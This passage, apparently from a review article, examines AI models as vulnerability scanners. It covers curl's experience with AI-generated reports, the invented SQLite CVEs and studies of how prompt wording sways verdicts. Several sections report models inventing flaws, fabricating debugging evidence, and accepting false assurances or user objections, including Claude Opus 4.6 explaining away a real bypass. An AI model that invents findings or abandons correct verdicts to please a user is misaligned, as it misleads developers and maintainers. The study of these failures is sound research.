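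A model that doesn't acknowledge a gap may fill it with a guess. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) lists this among eight reasoning errors. In its example, a model guesses from a function's name or comments that the function releases memory, then treats the guess as fact.

Such guesses can also make a model too lenient. *QASecClaw* (2026) used a model to filter out false alarms from a rule-based scanner. The filter worked well on injection flaws, where the relevant code is usually visible. It did worse on code that mixes trusted and untrusted data, where the right verdict can depend on the application's design and security policy, and it discarded several real flaws.

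In other cases, the models had the information they needed. One Huntr report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker could use this to take over the server. The agreed score counted no loss of confidentiality because the flaw itself disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable rating rated that loss as high. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning went from overwriting files to running code, then to reading data. More documentation about the software would not have corrected this error, because the report already contained the facts and the models misapplied the CVSS rules to them.

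*Unearned Confidence* (2026), by the security scanner vendor Checkmarx, describes a case that is harder to classify. A Checkmarx researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether a repair to OpenEMR, a medical records program, was sufficient. The repair concerned file uploads, which OpenEMR also checks against a list of permitted types. The model identified a setting that controlled this check, treated the protection as optional, and called the repair insufficient. Another file in the project shows that the setting is on by default, but the model apparently did not look it up, although it could have.

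The researcher then pointed out the check and the default, and the model corrected itself. Checkmarx takes this as a sign that the model can understand such details but does not reliably consider them on its own. However, the model also accepted a false correction in the same researcher's second test. It had correctly found a way around a different repair, but when the researcher falsely told it that the attack had failed, it produced a convincing explanation of why. The model may therefore have changed its first verdict only because the researcher disagreed.

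## What have software maintainers received?

Anyone can run a model on an open-source project and send the maintainers whatever it reports. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to work out which findings are real. The curl project has kept an unusually full public record of this work, mostly on the blog of its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg.

### From invented reports to real bugs

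In April 2019, curl started a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays people who report vulnerabilities, on the HackerOne platform. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), researchers earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025.

Some of the reports, which Stenberg calls "slop", were entirely made up. The slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examine one that attributed a vulnerability to a function curl does not have. It included a fabricated debugging session as evidence of a crash that does not happen.

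AI may not have been the only cause of the decline. Stenberg suggests that researchers had already found the easiest flaws, and that the bounties attracted people who would argue endlessly for worthless findings. curl was also not typical. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply.

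curl ended the bounty and left HackerOne at the end of January 2026. It returned to the platform in March because GitHub's reporting system was not good enough, and from then on the reports were much better. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In November, Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave figures for 2026 as a whole and for one large batch from Anthropic.

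| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Invented reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Above 15% | No figure | No figure |
| 2025 | Below 5% | No figure | Very common |
| March and April 2026 | 15–16% | Many more than before | No longer a problem |
| 2026 up to November | Above 11% | About 43% | Practically gone since spring |
| Anthropic's batch, November 2026 | 11% (5 of 45) | 80% (36 of 45) | None |

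Some reports are still not useful, even though the invented ones have stopped. If the share of confirmed vulnerabilities stayed near 15% for most of 2026, about four in ten reports described neither a vulnerability nor a bug. In one week of April, seven reports led to one confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg writes in his newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026) that several recent reports were really about unclear documentation.

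When someone asked on social media what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But curl had ended its bounty only weeks earlier, so people who had been reporting invented flaws for money no longer had a reason to.

Other projects' experience suggests that better tools were a large part of the explanation. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, Willy Tarreau says the Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to about ten a week, with slop making up the whole increase, and then to five to ten a day in 2026. He says most of these reports are now correct. In a poll that Stenberg calls unscientific, people from more than two dozen projects said they were seeing the same trend.

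### Bugs that are not vulnerabilities

Stenberg writes in his slides that AI is great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context". He finds AI tools much better than traditional analysers. They detect when a comment disagrees with the code below it, and they can examine code for systems on which curl's developers cannot run their other tools. They also draw on a good deal of knowledge about the network protocols that curl uses. Their reports often include a test that triggers the problem, and producing that test used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's work.

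The usual mistake in these reports is to call an ordinary bug a vulnerability. In May 2026, curl received the results of a scan of 178,000 lines of its code with Anthropic's Mythos, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, reports that curl's security team accepted only one, which was of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. The scan also listed about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and almost none were false positives.

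The batch of 45 came from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects. curl's maintainers agreed that 41 of the 45 findings (91%) pointed to a real problem, but they accepted only five as vulnerabilities. Of the other four findings, three were not bugs, and the fix proposed in the fourth would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

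Some of that gap exists because curl has been getting stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. A year earlier, the project might have accepted a few of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

Many of the rejected reports involve combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. In others, the combination fails every time, so a programmer who tried it would notice immediately. These reports describe real bugs and steps that trigger them, unlike the reports that invent an earlier breach. The model would need to know how applications use curl in practice to see that such a bug threatens nobody, and curl's code contains little of that information. Stenberg notes that human reporters also struggle to tell a bug from a vulnerability.

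curl can't simply ignore minor vulnerabilities. The CVE system has an appeals process, so if curl refuses to give a real vulnerability an entry, another organisation can do it instead.

One of Anthropic's reports was far more serious. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used OSS-Scanner to find a flaw in curl that could, in rare circumstances, let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. Curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It was only the third high-severity flaw in curl since 2021, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Most of Anthropic's reports were minor, but a team that had stopped reading them for that reason would have missed this one.

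### Useful reports and tired maintainers

Stenberg rejects the advice he often receives to ignore AI-generated reports, because doing so would leave real vulnerabilities in the software. Before the Mythos scan, three other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl within about ten months. One of these tools belongs to AISLE, whose staff have found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person. Stenberg describes the project's experience with the company as entirely positive, and credits both the tool and the skilled people who check and support its findings.

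Other maintainers also value the findings. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, commented under Stenberg's April post that some newly reported bugs were more than ten years old. A harmless old bug can become exploitable when someone adds a new feature, so the developer expects early repairs to save work later. Catanzaro says there is "zero hope" of maintaining good software in 2026 without AI scanning. He wants GNOME projects to stop banning AI-generated reports, even though invented crash records are still "not uncommon" in the ones he sees.

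Accurate reports can take more work than invented ones. A maintainer has to confirm the problem, judge its severity, write a fix, identify the affected versions and prepare a public notice. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes between hours and days, and good reports take longer. The reports often run to hundreds of lines and rarely include a usable fix.

By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024, and Stenberg was spending almost all of his time on them. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July to give its maintainers a rest. Since late October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, partly so that others can help assess them. By November, it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

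Companies that scan their own software face similar costs. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a security vendor, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000 before any repairs.

### How invented flaws entered the public catalogue

People can sometimes add a flaw to the public CVE catalogue without convincing anyone who knows the software. Many software makers, including curl, assign CVE numbers for their own products, and people who report a flaw to curl have to convince its developers. For other software, people can request a number from MITRE through a public form.

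In July 2026, the catalogue gained a batch of entries that linked to descriptions in a newly created GitHub repository. Many were about SQLite, a widely used database program. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports that JFrog, a software security company, examined all 55 descriptions in the repository and found that 54 were invented. The other described a real bug, but its catalogue entry included unverified details.

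Berger documents the tests of six SQLite entries in detail. Two placed the flaw in functions that did not exist in the version of SQLite they named. One cited line 3,555 of a file with 2,706 lines, and another described a fix that SQLite's developers never made. JFrog's researchers also ran the supplied proofs of concept on official copies of SQLite, using a tool that detects memory errors. Three ran normally. The other three were not valid input, so SQLite rejected them before reaching the supposedly faulty code.

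The entries passed through several organisations, none of which had to reproduce the flaws:

1. Someone filled in MITRE's form, which does not verify the sender's identity and lets the sender propose a severity score.
2. MITRE assigned the numbers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that organisations that assign numbers for other people's software mostly trust the sender, because they often lack the money or equipment to check. MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers, according to Hipp (2026), in *Fake CVEs against SQLite*.
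3. The US government's National Vulnerability Database copied the entries. Its staff used to analyse each new entry by hand, but they cut back sharply in February 2024 because there were too many. Three of the six that Berger describes still carried "critical" scores.
4. Other organisations then relied on these records. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, first gave one of the invented flaws the maximum severity of 10.0, and lowered it to 7.6 a day later.

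The entries wasted other people's time as well. In Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*, someone traces the code step by step to show that one of the reported flaws does not exist. MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July, the day after the date on Berger's report. Hipp, who created SQLite, says MITRE acted because of pressure from others, since it ignores SQLite's own developers.

The descriptions were probably AI-generated. They resemble the invented reports that curl used to receive, and a program that detects AI-written text flagged them, although such programs are often wrong. But nobody has established who sent them or what instructions a model received. The sender may have asked for convincing fakes. The case is strong evidence that the catalogue accepts invented flaws, but it is little help in estimating how often a model invents one when someone asks for an honest scan.

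### More vulnerabilities on record

The catalogue received 48,196 entries in 2025, by Cisco Talos's count. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the catalogue had received more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, attributes most of the increase to AI.

Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year and puts the share at 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The share was almost the same for flaws found with AI tools, at 14 of 1,061 (1.3%).

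The other 98.6% may still be real vulnerabilities. Attackers need only a few useful flaws, and they ignore many that are hard to exploit or that affect obscure software. Recent entries have also had less time to attract attacks. But the yearly total has more than doubled, so even at the lower rate attackers would exploit more vulnerabilities than before.

The total is also a poor measure of how many flaws exist. Some entries describe flaws that aren't real, and the total depends on how software makers count flaws, as Mozilla showed when it changed its practice for Firefox.

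### Reports that nobody has fixed

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in other people's software. In November 2026, VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). (Glasswing is Anthropic's programme giving selected organisations early access to Mythos.) Only about 4% of the reported flaws were marked as fixed.

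A report can be correct even if the problem it describes has not been fixed. When Stenberg wrote about Anthropic's November batch, curl's maintainers had agreed that 41 of the problems were real but had not yet dealt with eleven of them. Projects with fewer developers may take much longer. VulnCheck says that software makers' security teams and open-source maintainers are overwhelmed with reports.

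An unanswered report is not necessarily correct either. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, ROI AI (2026) mentioned sending about a dozen reports to one project without anyone calling them invalid or duplicates. Jacob Bachmeyer, another participant, replied that most maintainers had probably stopped telling people when an AI-generated report was invalid. That was only his guess, but it is a good reason not to assume that maintainers agree with a report when they don't reply.

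Anthropic reports much higher accuracy. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate findings and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be valid. However, Anthropic lists 1,862 findings as reported to maintainers and another 3,225 as reported directly by the company, and warns that the second group may contain false positives. The two groups total 5,087, almost exactly VulnCheck's count. The 94.2% figure may therefore not apply to most of the reports maintainers are now working through.

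In an earlier review, VulnCheck questioned Anthropic's accuracy figure, then 91.4%, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. Withdrawn findings are a fair reason for doubt, but a duplicate can describe a real flaw. Anthropic says in *About this dashboard* that many of its reported findings were duplicates of its other findings, and that it stopped counting duplicates in November.

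The firms' 94% and the 11% from curl's batch can both be right. If "valid" means the problem exists, the 94% is best compared with the 91% of curl findings that pointed to a real problem. However, the two sets of findings came from different software, and developers had already scanned curl many times.

### What the reports show about the models

A maintainer's figures describe the reports that people chose to send. Suppose two people run the same model on a project, and it gives each of them the same 20 findings, four of them real. One person sends all 20, while the other tests them first and sends only the four real ones. The maintainers receive 24 reports, of which four are new vulnerabilities, four are duplicates and 16 are false. They confirm 17% of the reports, although the model's precision was 20% and all of the second person's reports were correct.

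Real senders differ in how much they check a model's output. GitHub's security lab checks its model's findings before reporting them, while Catanzaro says inexperienced people often paste in whatever a model writes. Most senders don't name the model they used, and maintainers don't see the prompts or the scans that found nothing. Stenberg usually infers AI use from a report's wording and length.

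A change in the share of confirmed reports can therefore have many causes besides a change in the models. When more people use similar tools, more of their reports are duplicates. When developers have already fixed the easy flaws, fewer real ones remain, and precision falls even if the scanner has not got worse. curl's figures also reflect the end of its bounty and its stricter definition of a vulnerability. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, relays a warning that figures for open source as a whole are hard to collect because each project is run independently.

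Maintainers' records are better evidence of what kinds of mistakes reach them and how much work those mistakes cause. Several projects independently describe a shift in 2026 from invented flaws to real bugs, though curl and GNOME both find that the reports still exaggerate the danger. Anthropic's batch of 45 findings is more informative than most submissions because it came from one known sender and curl's maintainers judged every finding. They also filed each one as a public GitHub issue, so anyone can read the report and dispute the verdict.

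## Does the wording of the request change the verdict?

One person may ask a model whether a file is safe, while another asks the same model to list the file's vulnerabilities. defnull suspects that asking for vulnerabilities leads models to invent them. Semgrep's prompt may have had this effect, because it told agents that people had already reported several flaws. Maintainers can't easily test the idea because they rarely see the prompt behind a report, but researchers can test it by varying the prompt while keeping the code the same.

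### The same code under different requests

Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models with differently worded prompts. They used 435 of PrimeVul's patched pairs of C and C++ functions, plus 1,242 vulnerable Java samples and 970 vulnerable Python samples. A neutral prompt asked the model to decide whether the code was safe or vulnerable. Other prompts also described the purpose of the review, the author of the code or the result of an earlier check. Psychologists have found that all three kinds of information can sway human judgment, through effects they call framing, halo and anchoring, respectively.

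The stated purpose of the review affected the verdict most. In one pair of prompts, the researchers added a sentence saying either that correctly passing safe code keeps development running smoothly or that missing a vulnerability can lead to a damaging breach. In another pair, they asked the model either to verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations of them.

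The table gives recall, followed by the false positive rate, for the neutral prompt and the two prompts with the largest average effects. (Two of Gemini's false positive rates and one of Claude's come from a calculation based on other published figures.)

| Model | Neutral request | Stress on passing safe code | Request for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% / 91% | 54% / 57% | 97% / 99% |
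| Llama 3.3 | 52% / 49% | 11% / 7% | 68% / 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% / 28% | 21% / 17% | 65% / 64% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39% / 38% | 17% / 12% | 76% / 75% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 82% / 83% | 51% / 43% | 92% / 96% |
| GPT 5.2 | 90% / 86% | 69% / 67% | 94% / 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% / 63% | 53% / 49% | 92% / 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% / 80% | 74% / 67% | 97% / 94% |
| Average | 69% / 65% | 44% / 40% | 85% / 85% |

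Stressing the value of passing safe code lowered recall by 25 points on average and the false positive rate by 25 points. Asking for violations raised recall by 16 points and the false positive rate by 20.

The other two prompts had much less effect. The warning about a breach left average recall almost unchanged, and the request to verify compliance lowered it by 3.5 points. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate a security review with preventing breaches, so the warning adds little, whereas keeping development running smoothly is not usually part of one. They did not test this explanation.

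The effect also appeared in Java and Python. The two statements about consequences produced an average difference in recall of 21 points in each of those languages, compared with 25 in C and C++. The Java and Python sets contain no safe code, so they can't be used to measure false positives.

A changed verdict is not always a mistake, because code can break a secure coding guideline without being vulnerable. A model that flags more code when prompted to look for violations may partly be responding to that wording. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that checking for compliance and looking for violations are different tasks. But the models still had to record on a form whether the code was vulnerable, and when prompted to look for violations, most of them marked almost all of it as vulnerable.

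### Authors and earlier checks

The next table shows how many points higher recall was with the more alarming description in each pair. A negative number means the model found more flaws with the reassuring one.

| Model | Junior developer instead of security expert | First-time instead of long-time contributor | Marked "vulnerable" instead of "safe" | Failed instead of passed a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
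| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 21 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18 | 46 | 41 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 17 | 25 | 17 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 22 | 11 | 28 | 10 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 | 26 | −9 | 22 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 0 | 28 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The description of the code's author strongly affected the five open models, even when it had little to do with security. The long-time contributor had a record of making the software faster, and the first-time contributor had submitted inefficient code to another project. This difference alone changed Llama 3.3's recall by 46 points, but it hardly affected the three commercial models.

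Both descriptions can change verdicts in the same direction, so the description may have had an effect even where the gap in the table is small. Claude's recall rose from 73% with the neutral prompt to about 83% when the prompt mentioned either the security expert or the junior developer, and its false positive rate rose from 63% to between 78% and 80%. For Qwen, mentioning either contributor raised recall from 39% to at least 64%.

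Claude's verdicts on individual functions also changed, but the changes nearly cancelled out. It found 12 vulnerabilities only when the code's author was the junior developer and 15 only when the author was the expert. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects of the author's reputation, but ordinary variation between runs could produce much the same pattern.

The direction of the effect is hard to predict. GPT 5.2 found more flaws in the expert's code, and its recall fell by 9 points when the prompt said an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable. Mistral also found fewer flaws after an explicit "vulnerable" verdict, but more when the prompt said only that the code had failed a check. Shahriar and colleagues could not explain these reversals. They are probably not due to random sampling, since the models behaved similarly in all three languages.

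Wording affected detection more for flaws that require some reasoning, such as a possible division by zero, than for those with a recognisable pattern, such as a write past the end of a buffer. Changing the author moved recall by an average of 17 points for the first group and 9 for the second. One reason may be that the models already found most flaws in the second group, so an alarming prompt could not raise recall much further. Stressing the value of passing safe code had almost the same effect on both groups.

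Of the 144 differences in recall across models, prompts and languages, 133 were statistically significant. Across three repetitions of the experiment on a smaller set, without Gemini, the differences typically varied by about three points. Setting the temperature to zero had little effect.

### More findings, but no better at telling code apart

In most cases, a prompt that raised recall raised the false positive rate by about as much. Shahriar and colleagues plotted the two changes against each other for all 48 combinations of model and prompt pair on the C and C++ functions, and found a slope of 0.994 and a correlation of 0.965. Precision mostly stayed close to one half, which is no better than guessing.

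The wording changed the models' threshold for flagging code without improving their ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code. Only 14 of the 48 combinations included a prompt that, compared with the neutral request, raised recall more than it raised false positives. The largest advantage was 3.6 points, about equal to the normal variation between runs.

The even exchange is partly due to how badly the models did on this test. With the neutral prompt they flagged 69% of vulnerable functions and 65% of repaired ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. A better scanner would not necessarily add one false positive for each real flaw it gained. For the scanner with a d′ of 1.5 described earlier, lowering the threshold from high to middle raises recall by 57 points and the false positive rate by 21. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that alarming words don't give a model an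 ability it lacks, but weaker evidence that a capable scanner gains nothing from being asked to look harder.

When most code is safe, even an equal rise in both rates adds far more false findings than real ones. Suppose Claude's rates in this experiment held for a project with 1,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable. The neutral request would produce 7 real findings and 628 false ones. Asking for violations would produce 9 real findings and 908 false ones, so the developers would have to read 280 more false findings to find two more vulnerabilities.

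Some of the extra findings counted as real may also be wrong. Shahriar and colleagues examined nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 had called safe under the neutral prompt and when told the author was a junior developer, but vulnerable when told the author was a security expert. The model's explanation of the flaw was correct in only two cases, partly right in two, and clearly wrong in five.

One of the nine functions loads a saved machine-learning model and assumes certain names in the file are unique, so a file with duplicate names crashes the program. GPT 5.2 missed this and instead reported that the code kept a pointer to memory that might no longer be valid, a problem the function does not have. A test that scores only the label counts this as a correct detection, although a developer who followed the report would look for the wrong bug.

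*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) calls this mismatch the "Verdict–Diagnosis gap". Its benchmark for reviews of proposed edits separately scores whether the verdict is right, whether the review identifies the actual vulnerability, and whether it supports the claim with evidence from the project. Nine functions and one model are too few to show how common the problem is, but they are a good reason not to assume that the 16-point rise in recall means 16 points more usable findings.

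### When the context is relevant

Some of this information is arguably relevant to the verdict. A junior developer may well make more security mistakes than an expert, and a scanner that ignored an earlier warning would discard evidence.

Shahriar and colleagues offer two replies. First, if the context only made the models inspect the code more closely, the false positive rate should not rise, because they would find nothing wrong with safe code. Second, reassuring prompts often made models miss flaws that they had found without any context, even though a reassuring author does not remove a flaw.

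These replies do not fully settle the matter, because both observed changes are compatible with a reasonable use of the context. A sensible reviewer who expects more flaws in a beginner's code will flag it on less evidence, which raises both recall and false positives, and will miss more flaws in code by an expert who is usually right. A statement that false alarms cause delays is also a fair reason to demand more evidence before raising one.

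The invented explanations are better evidence of bias, because no fact about the author can justify reporting a flaw that isn't there. The large effect of a contributor's record on efficiency is better evidence too. GPT 5.2's tendency to flag less code after an earlier "vulnerable" verdict is also hard to defend as a use of evidence.

The experiment could not show whether an earlier verdict from a useful tool would help. The researchers attached the same verdict to vulnerable and repaired functions, so it contained no information about which was which. A real analyser's verdict would at least sometimes distinguish them.

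The models also had little opportunity to reason. They had to give their verdict first, in a fixed format, and could explain it in at most ten words. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may have constrained the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better in the test by Dahiya and colleagues, though that test did not use closely matched repairs. Every sample was also a single function, so the results may not apply to an agent that can search a project and run the code.

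### Claims that a model can check

A model can verify information about a particular line of code, unlike a general verdict. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models do so. They wrote an analyser for C and C++ that lists the risky operations in a function, such as reading from an array, and notes which checks protect each one. They gave models true or false notes about the same operations and let them reason step by step before answering.

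Some notes falsely told the model that a vulnerable function already contained the missing check, and others that a repaired function still lacked it. Both claims referred to the code, and a careful reader of the function could refute them. The table shows the share of correct verdicts from the first four model configurations that Liu and Gao tested.

| Model | Flaws found with true notes | With false assurances | Repaired functions cleared with true notes | With false warnings |
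|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate by 11 points. The 14-point drop for deepseek-v4-pro was not statistically significant because that model was tested on only 29 vulnerable functions with both kinds of note. Liu and Gao later tested seven models, and false assurances lowered the detection rates of four by 13 to 19 points. False warnings did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the eleven configurations and improved it for two.

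This seems to be because the models checked warnings more often than assurances. In its written answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. When warned that a check was missing, it usually went to that line, found the check and concluded that the note was wrong. It often just repeated assurances as fact.

An assurance may also be harder to refute, because the model has to establish that something is absent. But when Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check every claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings. So it could usually find the error, but often did not look for it during an ordinary review. Qwen-plus showed a different pattern, disputing assurances slightly more often than warnings.

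Liu and Gao argue that this qualifies the conclusion that context only moves a threshold. If context only changed a model's willingness to flag code, false assurances and false warnings should be about equally persuasive, but on average the assurances were more persuasive. However, they tested assurances only on vulnerable functions and warnings only on repaired ones, and "safe" verdicts became more common in both cases. A general tendency to answer "safe" when a note is false would produce the same numbers. The disputes in the written answers make the checking explanation more convincing, but without tests of false warnings on vulnerable functions, it is impossible to say whether warnings help models distinguish vulnerable code from safe code overall.

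Giving a model every true note from the analyser raised accuracy by only about two points, which could be chance. In an earlier trial on 30 pairs, deepseek-chat judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them. When Liu and Gao presented the same notes as a checklist, the model judged only five or six pairs correctly, because it more often declared the function safe after finishing the list.

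Careful instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Liu and Gao presented each assurance as a claim that the tool had reported and the model should verify. On 83 vulnerable functions, this raised detection from 64% to 82%. On 66 new ones, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not statistically significant. They had chosen this wording because it performed best of four on the first set, so part of its success there was probably luck. The same can happen to anyone who tries several prompts on a few examples and keeps the best one.

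Checking the notes in a separate request worked better for deepseek-chat. The model first compared each note with the code, and the review prompt then listed the notes that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised the share of flaws found despite false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and could be due to chance.

### Requests that contain an opinion

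Developers often tell an assistant what they think of their code. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) examines how this affects the detection of *code smells*, which are signs of poor design, such as a class with too many responsibilities, that make software harder to maintain. Code smells are not vulnerabilities, so the results are only indirect evidence about security scanning.

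The researchers gave two small open models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 700 code samples, about 18% of which contained a smell. The misleading prompts said the code was clean because it followed good design principles, because a static analyser had found nothing, or because the user was completely confident. These prompts changed between 38% and 73% of the verdicts, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of smell. The claim about the static analyser had the largest effect, and with it recall was 4% or lower in seven of the eight combinations of model and smell.

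The experiment probably exaggerates how easily an opinion alone would sway these models. Each misleading prompt also told the model to give the code a severity of "none", so a model that complied was following an instruction as well as accepting a claim. Fahad and colleagues also report that the models wrongly agreed with the prompt in up to 100% of cases, but that can't be right if about 82% of the code was clean. The figure presumably includes cases where the models were right to agree.

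For one type of smell, Qwen apparently answered "none" for all 175 samples under every misleading prompt. This changed 127 of its verdicts, so it must have reported the smell in 127 samples under the neutral prompt, several times the number that probably had it. The misleading prompts made Qwen miss every real smell, but they also removed a larger number of false alarms. Stressing the value of passing safe code has a similar effect. A high rate of changed verdicts therefore does not indicate whether the verdicts got worse.

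Fahad and colleagues also tried a prompt that labelled the user's claim as unverified and told the model to collect evidence from the code before deciding. The share of changed verdicts fell to between 13% and 46%, and recall was 35% to 63%. This prompt included a checklist and rules for turning the evidence into a severity rating, so collecting evidence first may not account for all of the improvement. For long methods, Llama did about as well with one of the misleading prompts as with this one.

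The way a user expresses an opinion matters too. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared questions with statements that contained the same claim. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten statements that differed in certainty, point of view and whether they affirmed or denied the claim.

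Two models then scored the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement. Answers to questions scored close to zero, while answers to statements scored higher by about 24% of the scale's full range. Scores also rose with the user's certainty, from a plain claim to "I believe" to "I am convinced". They were higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

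Turning a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model rewrote the statement, so that the answering model never saw the original. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's shorter account of this work, advises users to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it.

That advice is plausible for code review, where a developer could ask whether a function is vulnerable instead of saying that it is safe. But Dubois and colleagues chose questions without a clear right answer, so their scores measure the tone and balance of a reply, not its accuracy. Whether a piece of code has a particular flaw usually does have a right answer, and the model can look for it in the code. Phrasing a request as a question also gives the model less to agree with or praise, which may account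 for some of the difference in their scores.

The wording of a question can also favour one answer. *Prompt-Enhanced Software Vulnerability Detection Using ChatGPT* (2023) also asked whether the program was "correct", because the model might react to the word "buggy" without analysing the program. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, changing the prompt from checking compliance to finding violations altered many verdicts, although neither prompt stated an opinion about the code.

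### When a user disputes a finding

A developer may tell the model that an unwelcome finding is wrong. In *Pros and Cons! Evaluating ChatGPT on Software Vulnerability*, Yin (2024) tested how GPT-3.5, the model behind an early version of ChatGPT, responds to such a challenge. Whenever the model classified a C or C++ function correctly, Yin sent a second message asserting the opposite.

GPT-3.5 changed all but one of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts. The one it kept was its only correct "vulnerable" verdict for that type of flaw. It changed a much smaller share of its correct verdicts on safe functions, between 4% and 40% for most types of flaw.

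The difference is striking, but the test has weaknesses. The model had found only about 13% of the vulnerable functions, which left at most six correct verdicts for any one type of flaw. The original prompt also told it to answer "no" when uncertain. If an objection made the model less certain, that instruction alone could explain why it switched to "safe" so readily.

The functions came from BigVul, where many "vulnerable" labels are wrong, so the model may sometimes have been right to withdraw its finding. Yin also reports only what happened after correct verdicts. Without the same figures for incorrect verdicts, it is unclear whether objections made the model less accurate overall or only made it change its answers.

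There is less evidence on newer models. In the case described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed two ways around a security fix, and a Checkmarx researcher confirmed by hand that one of them worked. The researcher then raised a false objection to this finding, and the model accepted the objection. A developer who was defensive about the code could have sent the same objection and received an equally convincing explanation of why the fix was sound.

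Pressure to reconsider can also produce false alarms. In their trial on 30 pairs, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to revisit its verdicts in light of the issues the analyser had raised. It changed seven verdicts, in five cases by flagging a function that the developers had already repaired.

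## Does training for helpfulness cause over-reporting?

In many of the errors described so far, the model seems to give people the answer they asked for. Developers train chat models to produce answers that people rate highly, so a model asked to find flaws might list some even when the code has none. If this training causes the false findings, AI companies could reduce them by changing what they reward. If the models instead misread code or lack facts about its deployment, changing the rewards might only make them report fewer flaws overall, including real ones.

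### Who makes the claim

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Cloudflare's chief security officer, Grant Bourzikas, describes testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other models on more than fifty of the company's own projects. He writes that a model asked to find bugs "will find them, whether the code has any or not". Good human researchers say how confident they are, but the models hedge with words such as "possibly" and "potentially", and these hedged findings vastly outnumber the solid ones.

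Cloudflare's statement describes the models' behavior without explaining it. Cloudflare gives no counts and doesn't mention scanning code it knew to be safe. The statement is also too strong if taken literally, since Codex 5.3 correctly cleared about 85% of the safe functions in the test by Dahiya and colleagues.

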